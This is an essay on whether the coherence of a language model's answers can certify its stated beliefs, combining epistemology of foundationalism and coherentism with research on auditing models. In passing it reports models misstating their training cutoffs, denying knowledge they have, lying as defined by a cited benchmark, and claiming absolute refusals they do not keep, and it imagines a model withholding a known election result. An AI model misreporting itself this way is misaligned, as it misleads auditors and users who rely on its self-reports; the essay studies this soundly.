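# Can Coherence Certify an AI Model's Stated Beliefs Without Ground Truth?

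## What it would mean to certify a model's beliefs by their coherence

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Auditing such a model means checking how far people can rely on its answers. In most audits, the auditor asks the model questions, compares its answers with an answer key and reports the share that match. The key holds the ground truth, which here means correct answers that the auditor knows from a source other than the model.

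Many questions have no answer key to check a model against. Chess is the clearest case, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts with it. People can see that a chess program wins its games, but they can't grade its evaluation of a single position, because the program plays better than any of them. Forecasts can't be graded until the event happens. Other questions are about the model itself, such as what text it learned from, how sure it is of an answer, and what rules it follows. The developer may have records that answer some of these questions, but an outside auditor may have none.

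Without ground truth, an auditor can still ask the model a few hundred related questions and check whether the answers fit together. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and the reasons for belief, have long argued about how much such fit is worth. Coherentists hold that beliefs can be justified by fitting into a wider system, while foundationalists hold that some beliefs must have support of their own before fit can add any. An auditor who trusts a model because its answers fit together is siding with the coherentists, perhaps without noticing.

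### Refuting, supporting and certifying

A coherence audit can at least show that some of a model's stated beliefs are wrong, and a single violation is enough to show it. Fluri and colleagues imagine a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so the model has to give at least 50% to that as well. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. The auditor can tell this without knowing anything about Argentina's team, but can't tell which number is wrong. The auditor learns much less from finding no violations, because for most rules it is hard to prove that a model never breaks them. Usually the auditor can report only that no violation has turned up so far.

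A more ambitious audit would support the model's statements by making them more probable. The standard comparison is with witnesses in court, whose testimonies can lead to a verdict when they agree, even though each alone would be too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces this comparison to the philosopher C. I. Lewis. How much the agreement supports the verdict depends heavily on whether the witnesses have talked to each other. A supported statement can also still be very likely false, for example when the evidence raises its probability from 5% to 10%.

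To certify a statement is to give grounds for accepting it as true, which takes more than failing to find errors or slightly raising the statement's probability. Even people can pass a consistency test and still often be wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written. The consistency rule was that nobody may rank post A above post B and also B above A. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, and 60% of them were correct on the test set, where chance is 50%. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately difficult data to test a range of machine methods that work without correct labels, and found none that performed reliably.

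### A model that is wrong about its own training

An invented case will help to keep these results apart. Suppose an auditor questions a model about itself and it makes three statements:

- Its training data end in January 2026.
- It knows nothing of events after that month.
- It has no information about an election held in March 2026.

The statements are consistent, meaning that none of them contradicts another. They also support each other. If the model's data stop in January, we would expect it not to know about later events, including the March election. Conversely, if it knows nothing about that election, this suggests that its data stopped before March. "Coherence" here means consistency together with this kind of mutual support, where each statement is more likely given the others. Beliefs can be consistent without supporting each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism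 in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes that Joan is sitting, that 2+2=4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday.

Now suppose that training actually ran to May 2026, and that the model retained the election result and much else from the spring. All three statements are then false, but they are as coherent as before, because whether they fit together doesn't depend on when training stopped. A question about April might lead the model to contradict itself. If it declines to answer that question too, the auditor has one more statement that fits the others.

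Models do misstate their cutoff, the date at which their training data end, sometimes by years. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a large set of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the date at which the quality of each model's answers fell sharply. They then compared that date with the cutoffs stated by the developer and the model.

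| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Date found by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | late 2023 | November 2024 | late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

GPT-4o gave its cutoff date correctly, and Grok-4 was off by about a year. An auditor who has only the model's answer can't tell whether it is right. The auditor also can't reliably check the answer against the developer's stated date. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), developers publish cutoffs to warn users where answers become unreliable, and a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

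The closest real counterpart to the invented audit comes from finance. People often test a model's ability to forecast markets on past months, but the test is worthless if the model has already read the outcome. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, therefore built a set of 2,226 dated US facts, covering economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. They asked each model for the value, and separately asked it to pick a value and say whether it knew the answer or was guessing. Excluding facts a model could get right by repeating last month's figure, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time. It claimed to know 38% of the full set. On the facts it said it did not know, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but picked the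 correct figure, 55.51, from four candidates.

When GPT-5 said it knew a value, it was right 95% of the time, so its claims are evidence of which facts it knows. But they don't certify this, because many of the facts it said it didn't know were ones it did know. Anyone who kept only those facts, in order to test GPT-5 on things it didn't know, would not have had a clean test.

It can be unclear which date counts as the right answer. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of another model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell to chance after the middle of 2021, while Pęzik and colleagues, who asked about news, found its last drop in accuracy in September 2023. The developer gives the date as December 2023. A date can be correct for the end of the training data but wrong for the end of the model's knowledge, so the invented case has to stipulate that the model kept what it read.

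### Justification is not truth

Coherence could still justify a belief, even though three coherent statements turned out false. Justification is, roughly, having good reasons for a belief, and good reasons can lead to a false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had good reasons to accept Newton's physics and were wrong. A belief can also be true without being justified, as when someone believes the sky is blue because a horoscope told them so.

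So an auditor could have excellent grounds for certifying a statement and still be mistaken, and one false but coherent set of statements does not refute coherentism. But in the invented case, the statements fit together equally well whether training stopped in January or in May, so the auditor needs some reason to think that true statements fit together in this way more often than false ones do. Without one, it is hard to see what coherence adds to the case for certifying them.

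Defining truth as coherence would remove the worry, and some philosophers have defined it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, the theory holds that a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with a particular set of other propositions, which the theory has to specify. Brand Blanshard argued for the theory in 1939 from a premise that auditors will recognise, that nothing guarantees a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches an objective reality. Because he took coherence to be the test of truth, he inferred that truth can't consist in matching such a reality. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if coherence is an infallible test. If it is a good but fallible test, truth can still consist in matching reality.

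Coherentism about justification is separate from the coherence theory of truth, and most of its modern defenders reject that theory or do without it. They think a belief can be justified by its fit with other beliefs while the world makes it true or false. Only coherentism about justification matters for audits. The coherence theory of truth would give little help even to an auditor who accepted it, because the set of propositions that a true one must cohere with is never just one speaker's answers. On one version, it is the largest consistent set of propositions that actual people now believe, and a model's account of its own training would have to cohere with that set.

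### Every reason needs a reason

The regress problem is the easiest way to see what coherentists and foundationalists disagree about. Suppose someone says Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, then admits that the cancer is only a hunch. Most people would then drop the conclusion about Fred's death too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* draws a general principle from this case, that a belief can justify another only if it is justified itself. But then each reason needs a further reason, and no belief seems to be justified until the whole chain is in place.

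The invented model shows that such a chain can quickly become circular. When asked why it has no information about the March election, it cites its January cutoff. When asked to justify that cutoff, it may answer that it has no information about later events. When asked for an example of such an event, it names the election.

Philosophers who think beliefs can be justified despite the regress disagree about how. Foundationalists say the chain stops at basic beliefs, which have some justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. Coherentists say beliefs can support one another as members of a system, so no stopping point is needed. Infinitists, who are few, say the chain can go on forever without undermining justification. A sceptic can reject all of these accounts and conclude that nobody is justified in believing anything, but an auditor who agreed would have no reason to audit a model's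 beliefs.

An answer key gives the auditor stopping points. Without one, a fact about the training run that someone has confirmed from outside would serve as a stopping point. The model's own reports might too, if a model's word about itself deserves some trust before anyone has compared it with anything else.

### The world, the model and what the model believes

That last possibility is one reason to separate a model's statements about the world from its self-reports, meaning its answers about what it believes or about its own rules, confidence, behaviour or inner states. Public records show what inflation was in June 2023, but checking a self-report requires evidence from training logs, the model's measured behaviour or the numbers inside it, and may take an experiment. The two kinds of statement still bear on each other. If the invented model named the winner of the March election, that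 statement about the world would refute one of its self-reports.

People's reports about themselves often seem to need no further justification. Someone who says they have a headache, for example, doesn't usually have to argue for it. It is doubtful that the same holds for models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, calls a self-report accurate if it is correct, and grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because training taught it to say so. Lindsey holds that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from invention, and so altered the models' internal activity directly to see whether their reports changed with it. *Understanding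 AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise calls for checking self-reports against independent evidence. If a model claims that some internal feature drives its answer, removing the feature should change the answer. Models' reports about their conduct also need checking, since Mittal (2026) found in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* that models that claim to refuse certain requests absolutely often comply with them.

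A model's statement may also not express anything the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish the statement, the belief and the ground truth. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the hearer to accept the statement. To find the belief, they ask about the same proposition several times in neutral terms, and they record no belief if the answers conflict. They use consistency to identify what the model believes, then check separately whether the belief is true, using an answer key.

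Because of this gap, "stated belief" is the safer term for what an auditor collects, meaning a proposition the model asserts, or gives a probability to, when asked. It may well be useful to talk about beliefs behind the statements. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds that a single inferred degree of belief predicts much of what the most capable models answer. But according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), although it is easy to catch a model in a contradiction, there is no obvious evidence for deciding which assertion it believes if it takes no actions.

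The hypothetical model never contradicts itself, so the auditor doesn't even have a contradiction to investigate. The auditor gets the same three statements whether the model is repeating a date it was trained to give or withholding an election result it has learned.

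## Foundationalism: beliefs that need no support from other beliefs

For most of the history of philosophy, almost everyone who wrote about knowledge was a foundationalist. Aristotle, Descartes, Locke and Hume disagreed about a great deal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts all four as holding that justification ends in basic beliefs. The main argument for the view starts from the regress problem. William Alston's *Two Types of Foundationalism* (1976) gives it a careful form, which comes to this:

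1. Some of our beliefs are justified.
2. If a belief gets its justification from other beliefs, those beliefs must be justified too.
3. Trace the support for a belief backwards, and each branch must stop at a basic belief, stop at an unjustified belief, loop back to where it started, or go on for ever.
4. A branch that stops at an unjustified belief has no justification to pass on.
5. A branch that loops back tells us that the belief is justified only if it is justified, which leaves open whether it is.
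6. However far we follow an endless branch, we only reach another belief that still needs support.
7. So every branch behind a justified belief stops at a basic belief.

Only the argument's opening premise rules out scepticism. Alston thought the case against endless branches was the weakest part of the argument. A person can have reasons without reciting them, so the common objection that nobody could recite an infinite series of reasons doesn't show that nobody could have one. Alston concluded only that justification is clearly possible if the branches end in basic beliefs, and not clearly possible if they never end. Coherentists mostly object to the picture of branches, in which justification passes from one belief to the next.

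Some foundationalists hold that an inference is justified only if the person also has a justified belief that the evidence supports the conclusion. Someone who predicts that Fred will die soon because the lifeline on his palm is short may be right about the line, but they also need some reason to think that short lifelines foretell early deaths. If every inference needs a further justified belief like this, every inference starts another regress. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, Alston thought this demanded too much of ordinary believers. His dog knew a walk was coming because it saw him getting out the chain, and dogs have no beliefs about what is evidence for what. The requirement is more plausible for an auditor, who has to explain why a model's answer is a reason to believe anything.

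### How secure a basic belief has to be

Classical foundationalists such as Descartes wanted basic beliefs to be certain or self-evident. This could mean that a basic belief is infallible, so that holding it guarantees its truth. "I exist" meets this standard, but so does a lucky guess at a difficult theorem, because a true theorem can't be false. Alternatively, the person's grounds for the belief could guarantee its truth. Someone's pain is grounds for believing they are in pain, and they couldn't have those grounds if the belief were false. But very few beliefs have grounds like that, and it is hard to use certainties about one's present experience to justify beliefs about tables, other people or even yesterday.

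Modest foundationalists accept basic beliefs that might be wrong. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, concedes that our perceptual justification is always defeasible, meaning that further information could take it away. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism*, a grandmother looks at her hand and believes she has hands. She might later learn that one is a very good prosthesis, but until then she is fully justified. On this view, a basic belief has enough support to serve as a premise for other beliefs and, if it is true, to count as knowledge.

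Weak foundationalism requires much less of basic beliefs. As Laurence BonJour described the position in 1985, each basic belief has only slight justification, too little to count as knowledge or to support another belief alone. Basic beliefs can do both only if they cohere with one another. This version matters most for a coherence audit because it lets agreement strengthen the justification of statements that each start with very little. Whether statements need even that much to start with is partly a question for probability theory.

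C. I. Lewis held that foundational beliefs must be certain. By his reasoning, a 90% chance of rain depends on further information, and if that information is only probable, it depends on something else in turn. Mark Pastin replied that a statement can start with some probability of its own.

James Van Cleve objects more specifically to the weak version, arguing that agreement among a person's apparent memories can make them more credible only if the person already has good justification for a belief about what those apparent memories are and for a generalisation that connects the facts remembered. The generalisation comes from memory, so memory must supply more than slight justification. In the invented audit of a model that says its training data end in January, the auditor can easily justify a belief about what the model said, because the transcript records it. But the January cutoff supports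 the model's ignorance of a March election only given the generalisation that models know little about events after their data end. The auditor should get that generalisation from a source other than the model under audit.

### What supports a basic belief

Bertrand Russell thought that acquaintance, meaning direct awareness of a thing, supports basic beliefs. This awareness is distinct from any belief about the thing. For example, a person absorbed in a conversation may lose awareness of a pain and then regain it. Later acquaintance theorists often add that the person must also be aware that the thought fits the experience, because someone looking at fuchsia might call it fuchsia by luck.

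Michael Huemer's account requires less. If something seems true to a person who has no reason to doubt it, they have some justification for believing it. A seeming is different from a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Belief alone would be poor support, since someone might just happen to believe that the number of grains of sand on a beach is even. But seemings can have bad origins too. If Jill's fear that Jack is angry makes his face look angry to her, many philosophers doubt that the look justifies her in thinking he is angry, though Huemer accepts that it does.

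Reliabilists judge a belief almost entirely by how it was formed. In Alvin Goldman's early version, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs and the believer has no good reason to doubt it. The believer doesn't have to know what the process was or that it is reliable. Perception starts from something other than beliefs, so if it is reliable, the beliefs it produces are basic. Reasoning starts from beliefs, so it only has to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually gives true conclusions when its premises are true.

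Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp case is a well-known problem for reliabilism. Unknown to him, a chip implanted in his head gives him very accurate beliefs about the temperature, which he has never checked. He seems to have no justification for believing that it is exactly 47 degrees, even though the process that produced the belief is reliable. Goldman replied that people in such cases do have reasons for doubt. Jack Lyons would allow basic beliefs only from perceptual systems, which excludes the chip. Reliabilism also faces the opposite problem. If a demon were deceiving a person with exactly our experiences, that person's beliefs would be unreliable but would seem no less justified than ours.

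### Why a basic belief is better than a guess

Critics say that holding a basic belief is arbitrary if the person has no further reason for it. Restricting basic beliefs to certainties would answer this objection but leave hardly any basic beliefs. The more common reply is that a basic belief, unlike a guess, has some feature that makes it likely to be true, such as a reliable origin. The person need not know about this feature. Alston, for instance, thought that a creature too unsophisticated to offer any reasons could still know there was a tree in front of it.

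Critics answer that if believers cannot see a belief's merits, it looks to them just like a guess. BonJour turned this into an argument against all basic beliefs. If a feature X is supposed to justify them, the believer needs reason to think that a given belief has X and that beliefs with X tend to be true. These are further beliefs, so the original belief was never basic. BonJour, who later became a foundationalist, was defending coherentism at the time, but the argument applies equally to coherentism. If X is "coheres with the rest of what I believe", the believer needs reason to think that their beliefs cohere and that coherent beliefs tend to be true.

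### Sellars's dilemma and Davidson's complaint

BonJour also gave the standard statement of a dilemma, which he found in Wilfrid Sellars's work, for the view that experience can stop the regress. An experience either presents the world as being some way or it doesn't. If it doesn't, as is arguably the case with the smell of a field of flowers, it is hard to see how it could be a reason to believe one thing and not another. If it does, what it presents can be false, as when the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal but are the same length, so the experience seems to need justification as much as a belief would.

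Pryor and Huemer accept that experience has content but deny that it needs justifying. People hold beliefs for good or bad reasons, but it makes little sense to ask for someone's reasons for the way a mug looks to them. Acquaintance theorists such as Richard Fumerton accept that awareness of a fact does not justify a belief by itself. They think a person needs no further justification when they are aware of the fact, the thought and the correspondence between the two.

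Donald Davidson, a coherentist, argued that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief." Sensations cause beliefs, he said, but explaining what caused a belief doesn't justify it, and if sensations carry information, they might be "lying". In *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea*, Howard-Snyder replies that no foundationalist thinks causing a belief is enough to justify it. They all add a further condition, for example that the experience makes the belief likely to be true. A pain has no propositional content, yet feeling one makes it overwhelmingly likely that "I feel pain" is true. Howard-Snyder also argues that if people had to establish that their experiences were accurate before relying on them, nobody would have any justified beliefs. He gives the example of his two-year-old twins, who couldn't establish this but can tell when the neighbour's dog is coming.

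This answers Davidson if making a belief probable can be enough to justify it. Sellars denied that it was enough for knowledge. *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (Sellars 1956) considers a "thermometer view", on which saying "This is green" expresses knowledge if the speaker reliably says it when looking at green things. Sellars thought the speaker must also know that such reports are reliable signs of green things. Observation and general knowledge then depend on each other. Alston argues that demands like this confuse knowing something with knowing that you know it. A person may need to know that their reports are reliable to know that they know something, but it doesn't follow that they need this to know the thing itself.

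### What could be basic in a model

Reports of one's own present states are the traditional foundations for people, so a model's self-reports seem like natural candidates. But an acquaintance theorist would require the model to be aware of those states, and Huemer would require something to seem true to it. Whether either ever happens in a language model is unsettled. A tendency to produce a certain sentence wouldn't be enough for Huemer, who distinguishes seemings even from inclinations to believe. A reliabilist doesn't require experience, so a model's report of its confidence could be basic if the state it describes reliably produces the report. Introspection experiments would have to test whether it does. A training cutoff is a poor candidate in any case, because it is a fact about the model's past, more like a person's date of birth, which people don't learn by introspection.

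Answers to factual questions may be better candidates for basic beliefs. Suppose a model recalls the capital of Peru directly from its training, without inferring it from anything else it believes. If that process usually gets capitals right, a reliabilist can treat the answer as a basic belief, assuming the model has beliefs at all. Lyons might not, since recalling text is hardly perception. But that reliability is specific to the process, so a long run of correct capitals is little reason to trust the model's statements about cutoffs.

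An auditor may also be unable to tell from a statement which process produced it. The invented model's statement that it has no information about the March election could come from a failed attempt to recall the election or from an inference based on its January cutoff. A reliabilist would judge the two cases differently. Failing to recall something could be a reliable guide to not knowing it, and the resulting belief could then be basic. An inference from the cutoff can be no more reliable than the model's belief about the cutoff.

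Perhaps nothing a model says can be a foundation. Bruce Aune argued in 1967 that any spontaneous claim, taken by itself, "carries almost no presumption of truth", and that clear-headed people accept a report only because of what they know about the speaker and the circumstances. In *Two Types of Foundationalism*, Alston replied that this is true of people who hear a claim but need not be true of the person who makes it. If you tell me that you have a headache, I have to rely on your being normal and knowing the language, but you don't. Alston wrote, "My access to p is through your access". An auditor is always in the hearer's position, so a belief that is basic for the model is still not basic for the auditor.

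### Having a basic belief and knowing that it is one

Suppose that reliabilism is correct and that some model has a basic belief about its own cutoff. The model doesn't need evidence that the process behind the belief is reliable, but an auditor who calls the belief basic does, because the auditor is claiming that a particular process produced the belief and that the process is usually right. Alston argued that such claims always rest on other beliefs. A belief is justified because of some further property it has, so anyone who says it is justified needs reason to think that it has the property and that having the property makes a belief justified.

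An auditor can't get evidence that a model is reliable from the model's answers alone. If the auditor asks a hundred questions and accepts each answer as true, the model will appear to have a perfect record, even if all hundred answers are wrong. The philosopher Stewart Cohen raised this problem about people's trust in their own senses. Reliabilists seem to allow someone to establish that their eyesight is reliable simply by using it. Some reliabilists accept this result and say that such reasoning may justify a person who has no doubts, even though it couldn't persuade a sceptic. This doesn't help auditors, because their job is to doubt the model. They need evidence from outside the model's statements, such as known answers to similar questions.

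Certifying a statement means giving grounds for it, which takes more than being justified in believing it. On Alston's account, to show that something is true, a person must cite true and adequate grounds that they are justified in accepting. If the audience has real doubts about those grounds, the person must be able to show that they are true as well. An auditor who just trusts a reliable model may have justified beliefs, as Truetemp does if reliabilism is right, but has no grounds to cite. A default right to believe speakers doesn't help much either, because it no longer applies when there is reason for doubt, and models often misstate their cutoffs.

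A training log could establish the model's training cutoff directly, but the auditor would then no longer need the model's answer. Outside evidence of a process's reliability is more useful because it also supports unchecked answers that the same process produced.

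## Coherentism: what coherence is and how it is said to justify

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), the best-known modern defence of coherentism, Laurence BonJour argued that justification belongs first to a person's whole system of beliefs, which is justified if it is coherent enough. A single belief is then justified by its place in that system. Most coherentists likewise reject the idea that one belief passes justification to another.

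Justification by coherence is different from arguing in a circle, though the two are easy to confuse. The model's reasoning in the invented audit was circular, because it used its January cutoff and its ignorance of later events to justify each other. In the Gifford Lectures' *Coherentism*, Alvin Plantinga explains why circular reasoning fails to justify beliefs. Basing a belief on itself adds nothing to its justification. Two beliefs based only on each other are no better justified, and it is hard to see why three or three hundred in a circle would be. He also asks whether, if a large enough circle did help, going round it twice would help twice as much.

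Plantinga doesn't think coherentists have to defend such circles, because he reads them as claiming that coherence produces justification, not that inference can transmit it in a circle. The model's belief about its cutoff would be justified by how well it fits with everything else the model believes, and no other belief would serve as a premise for it. He concludes that coherentists are foundationalists with unusual views about which beliefs are basic. But by "basic" he means only that the person doesn't hold the belief on the evidence of other beliefs, so coherentists can accept being called foundationalists without conceding much.

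Belonging to a coherent system can't be enough to justify a belief, though. Suppose the model also believes that its developer's office has a green carpet. This contradicts none of its other beliefs, and those may be very coherent, but it would be odd if their coherence justified it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a system can justify a belief only if the belief contributes to the system's coherence. Some beliefs in a system are also better justified than others, which a single coherence score for the whole system can't explain.

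### Five accounts of coherence

Coherentists have disagreed about what coherence is. The three statements from the invented audit are a test case for their definitions: the model's training data end in January 2026, it knows nothing about later events, and it has no information about an election held in March.

In 1934, A. C. Ewing required a coherent set to be consistent and each member to follow logically from the others taken together. The statement about the election follows from the model's claim to know nothing after January. But the cutoff doesn't follow from the other two statements, because a model could train on text from February and March and retain none of it. So the set fails, as nearly all sets of everyday beliefs would. Ewing's definition can also be satisfied trivially. If two unrelated but consistent statements are supplemented with a third that joins them with "and", each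 of the three follows from the other two.

C. I. Lewis replaced logical consequence with probability. He called a set of statements "congruent" if each is more probable when all the others are assumed true. If we call the three statements A, B and C, this means that P(A | B and C) > P(A), and likewise for B and C. The model's statements meet this condition. For example, a January cutoff becomes more likely, though not certain, if a model knows nothing after January and has no information about a March election.

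An auditor who looks for mutual support is using something close to Lewis's definition, which a set of statements can meet even if some of them are unrelated. Suppose the model adds that it can read French and that it answers French questions in French. Each of the five statements still gets support from the other four, because at least one of them supports it. The enlarged set is therefore congruent, although training dates have nothing to do with French. One remedy would be to measure how much support groups of statements, as well as single statements, get from the rest.

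BonJour's account deals with this case directly. He gave five criteria:

1. A coherent system is logically consistent.
2. It is less coherent if it combines beliefs with further beliefs that those very things are improbable.
3. It is more coherent the more inferential connections there are between its beliefs, and the stronger they are.
4. It is less coherent if it divides into parts with few connections between them.
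5. It is less coherent the more unexplained anomalies it contains.

The three original statements cohere well because they are consistent and the January cutoff explains the model's ignorance. BonJour thought explanatory connections of this kind especially valuable. The statements about French make the set less coherent because they split it into two separate groups. The set would contain an anomaly, though not a contradiction, if the model also said that it had once named the winner of the March election by pure luck.

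BonJour said little about how to combine the criteria. If one system has both more connections and more anomalies than another, it is unclear which is more coherent. Counting connections also favors larger systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs, but this only partly solves the problem. If every statement connects to every other, three statements have three connections, or one per statement, while ten statements have 45, or 4.5 per statement. A model could therefore seem more coherent just by saying more about the same subject.

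For Keith Lehrer, by contrast, a claim coheres with what a person accepts if the person can use what they accept to meet every objection to the claim. A critic might tell the model that its data really run to May. The model can partly answer this by saying that it knows nothing about April. But a critic might also point out that models often misstate their cutoffs and ask how this one could tell whether it had. None of the three statements concerns the model's reliability, so the model has no answer, and a set that passes Lewis's test fails Lehrer's. The model could add that its developer told it the date during training, but the critic could question that too. Lehrer denied that coherence in his sense is a feature of the whole system. Erik Olsson objects that it is hard to see how a belief could fit into a system except by making the whole more coherent.

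Paul Thagard treats coherence as a problem of sorting claims into those to accept and those to reject. If one claim explains another, they fit together, and we should accept both or reject both. If two claims contradict each other or offer rival explanations, we should accept one and reject the other. The best division follows these rules for as many pairs of claims as possible.

To apply this to the audit, suppose the auditor asked who won the election and observed that the model didn't name anyone. The model's explanation is that its data end in January, so it has no information about the winner. The rival explanation is that it has this information and is withholding the name.

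| Link between claims | Verdicts needed | Accept the model's account | Accept the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The January cutoff explains the lack of information | Same | Met | Met, by rejecting both |
| The lack of information explains the silence | Same | Met | Not met |
| Withholding explains the silence | Same | Not met | Met |
| Lack of information conflicts with withholding | Opposite | Met | Met |
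| The January cutoff conflicts with withholding | Opposite | Met | Met |

Both accounts respect four of the five links, and no division respects all five. If the links have equal weight, Thagard's method gives the auditor no reason to prefer either account. The auditor may think models rarely withhold such things, but that is a further claim that needs support.

The links are also symmetric. If we accept everything we rejected and reject everything we accepted, we respect exactly the same links. So the links alone don't determine whether we should accept a story or reject it. Thagard breaks the symmetry with a principle he calls data priority, under which reports of observations have some acceptability of their own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this makes his theory a form of weak foundationalism.

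A check for contradictions tests only for consistency, which is half of Ewing's definition of coherence and one of BonJour's five criteria. Consistency is also a poor reason to accept a claim. For example, the claims that the developer trained the model in Dublin and that it trained the model in Oslo are each consistent with everything the model has said.

Even consistency is hard to establish. If a model says that Jane is taller than Martha, Martha taller than Karen and Karen taller than Jane, an auditor who compares its statements two at a time will find nothing wrong. Checking every combination becomes impossible as the number of statements grows. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, quotes a calculation for 138 independent propositions, which have 2^138 possible combinations of true and false. A computer that checked each combination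 in the time light takes to cross a proton would need twenty billion years. Quicker methods exist for many sets of statements, but comparing a few hundred answers in pairs doesn't show that they are consistent as a set.

### Well-made fairy tales

A set of beliefs could meet all of BonJour's criteria and still be, in his words, "utterly out of contact with the world", because coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to each other. This is the isolation objection. Plantinga illustrates it with a climber called Ric, who is resting on a ledge when a burst of cosmic radiation freezes his beliefs. His partner later takes him to the opera, where he hears the music but still believes he is on the ledge. His beliefs are as coherent as they were on the mountain, when they were true.

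Plantinga also cites a real patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost thirty years of memories. In 1975, at the age of 49, the man thought he was 19 and that it was 1945. If the rest of his beliefs fitted with these, as Plantinga supposes, he was in much the same position as a model that is consistently wrong about its cutoff.

The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system of beliefs has equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it. Another model's stated beliefs might be that its data end in May, that it knows who won the March election, and that it declines to name the winner because its developer told it not to discuss recent politics. These beliefs fit together about as well as those in the January version. If coherence were enough for justification, each model would be justified in believing its own version, even if both had trained on the same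 text.

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, raised both worries long before BonJour. In *The Foundation of Knowledge*, Schlick (1934) attacked the coherence theory of truth, which he attributed to Otto Neurath. He argued that if coherence were the test of truth, a fairy tale without contradictions would be as true as a chemistry textbook. He could set his tale on a distant star, where no observation would conflict with it, or he could equally well demand that everyone else change their statements to fit it. He also argued that someone who starts with contradictory statements can restore consistency by dropping different ones, and so arrive at any number of incompatible systems.

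Schlick took coherence to be merely the absence of contradiction, which a coherentist could call the weakest version. But his objection also applies to a stronger version that requires plenty of explanations and few anomalies, because a good novel has both. Schlick suspected that defenders of coherence thought it sufficient because they took their examples from science, where the statements already come from observation. In his view, whether a statement is open to correction depends almost entirely on where it came from, and hardly at all on how many other statements we would have to change to keep it.

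His argument applies only partly to justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rival systems are not a problem in themselves, since more than one might be justified. The more serious worry is that coherence may not be a guide to truth.

### Letting the world in

Coherentists have mostly responded by giving some beliefs a special role. Nicholas Rescher starts from "truth-candidates", propositions with something in their favour. A fairy tale has nothing in its favour, so it is not a candidate. If the candidates conflict, Rescher forms every consistent set of them that would become inconsistent if we added another candidate, and then chooses the most plausible set.

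If the auditor finds an old transcript suggesting that the model knows who won the March election, and counts that as a fourth candidate, there are two such sets. One contains the model's three original statements, and the other contains the January cutoff and the new claim, which are compatible because a user might have told the model the result. Rescher's method then depends on which set is more plausible, and his notion of plausibility has no obvious connection with mutual support. His truth-candidates also have something in their favour before anyone compares them, which looks very like weak foundationalism. Lewis openly accepted such a starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he held that what we seem to remember has some credibility just because we seem to remember it.

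BonJour tried to do without any such initial credibility. He relied on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without inference. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) gives the example of someone who looks at a desk and finds that they believe there is a red book on it. Something outside the person's system of beliefs causes this belief, but BonJour held that its justification comes from inside the system. The person also believes that the red-book belief is a visual belief about the colour of a medium-sized object, that the conditions are good, and that such beliefs are usually true in good conditions. Together, these beliefs support the conclusion that there is probably a red book on the desk. A belief that the car which just sped past was a Lotus would not have the same support.

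BonJour's Observation Requirement generalises this. A system of beliefs about the world can be justified only if it includes laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs, some of them introspective. Someone must also actually hold the system, a condition meant to exclude fairy tales, and the system must remain coherent and fairly stable over the long run.

The Gifford Lectures' *BonJourian Coherentism* sets out BonJour's argument that a system of beliefs is likely to be true if it stays coherent for a long time as new observations arrive, without constant revision. Any of those observations could conflict with what the person already believes, so the best explanation for lasting coherence is that the system roughly matches the world. A deceiving demon could also explain it, but BonJour argued that the demon is less probable even before we look at any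 evidence. He admitted that a match with the world was also "highly unlikely" before any evidence, and claimed only that it was more likely than the alternatives.

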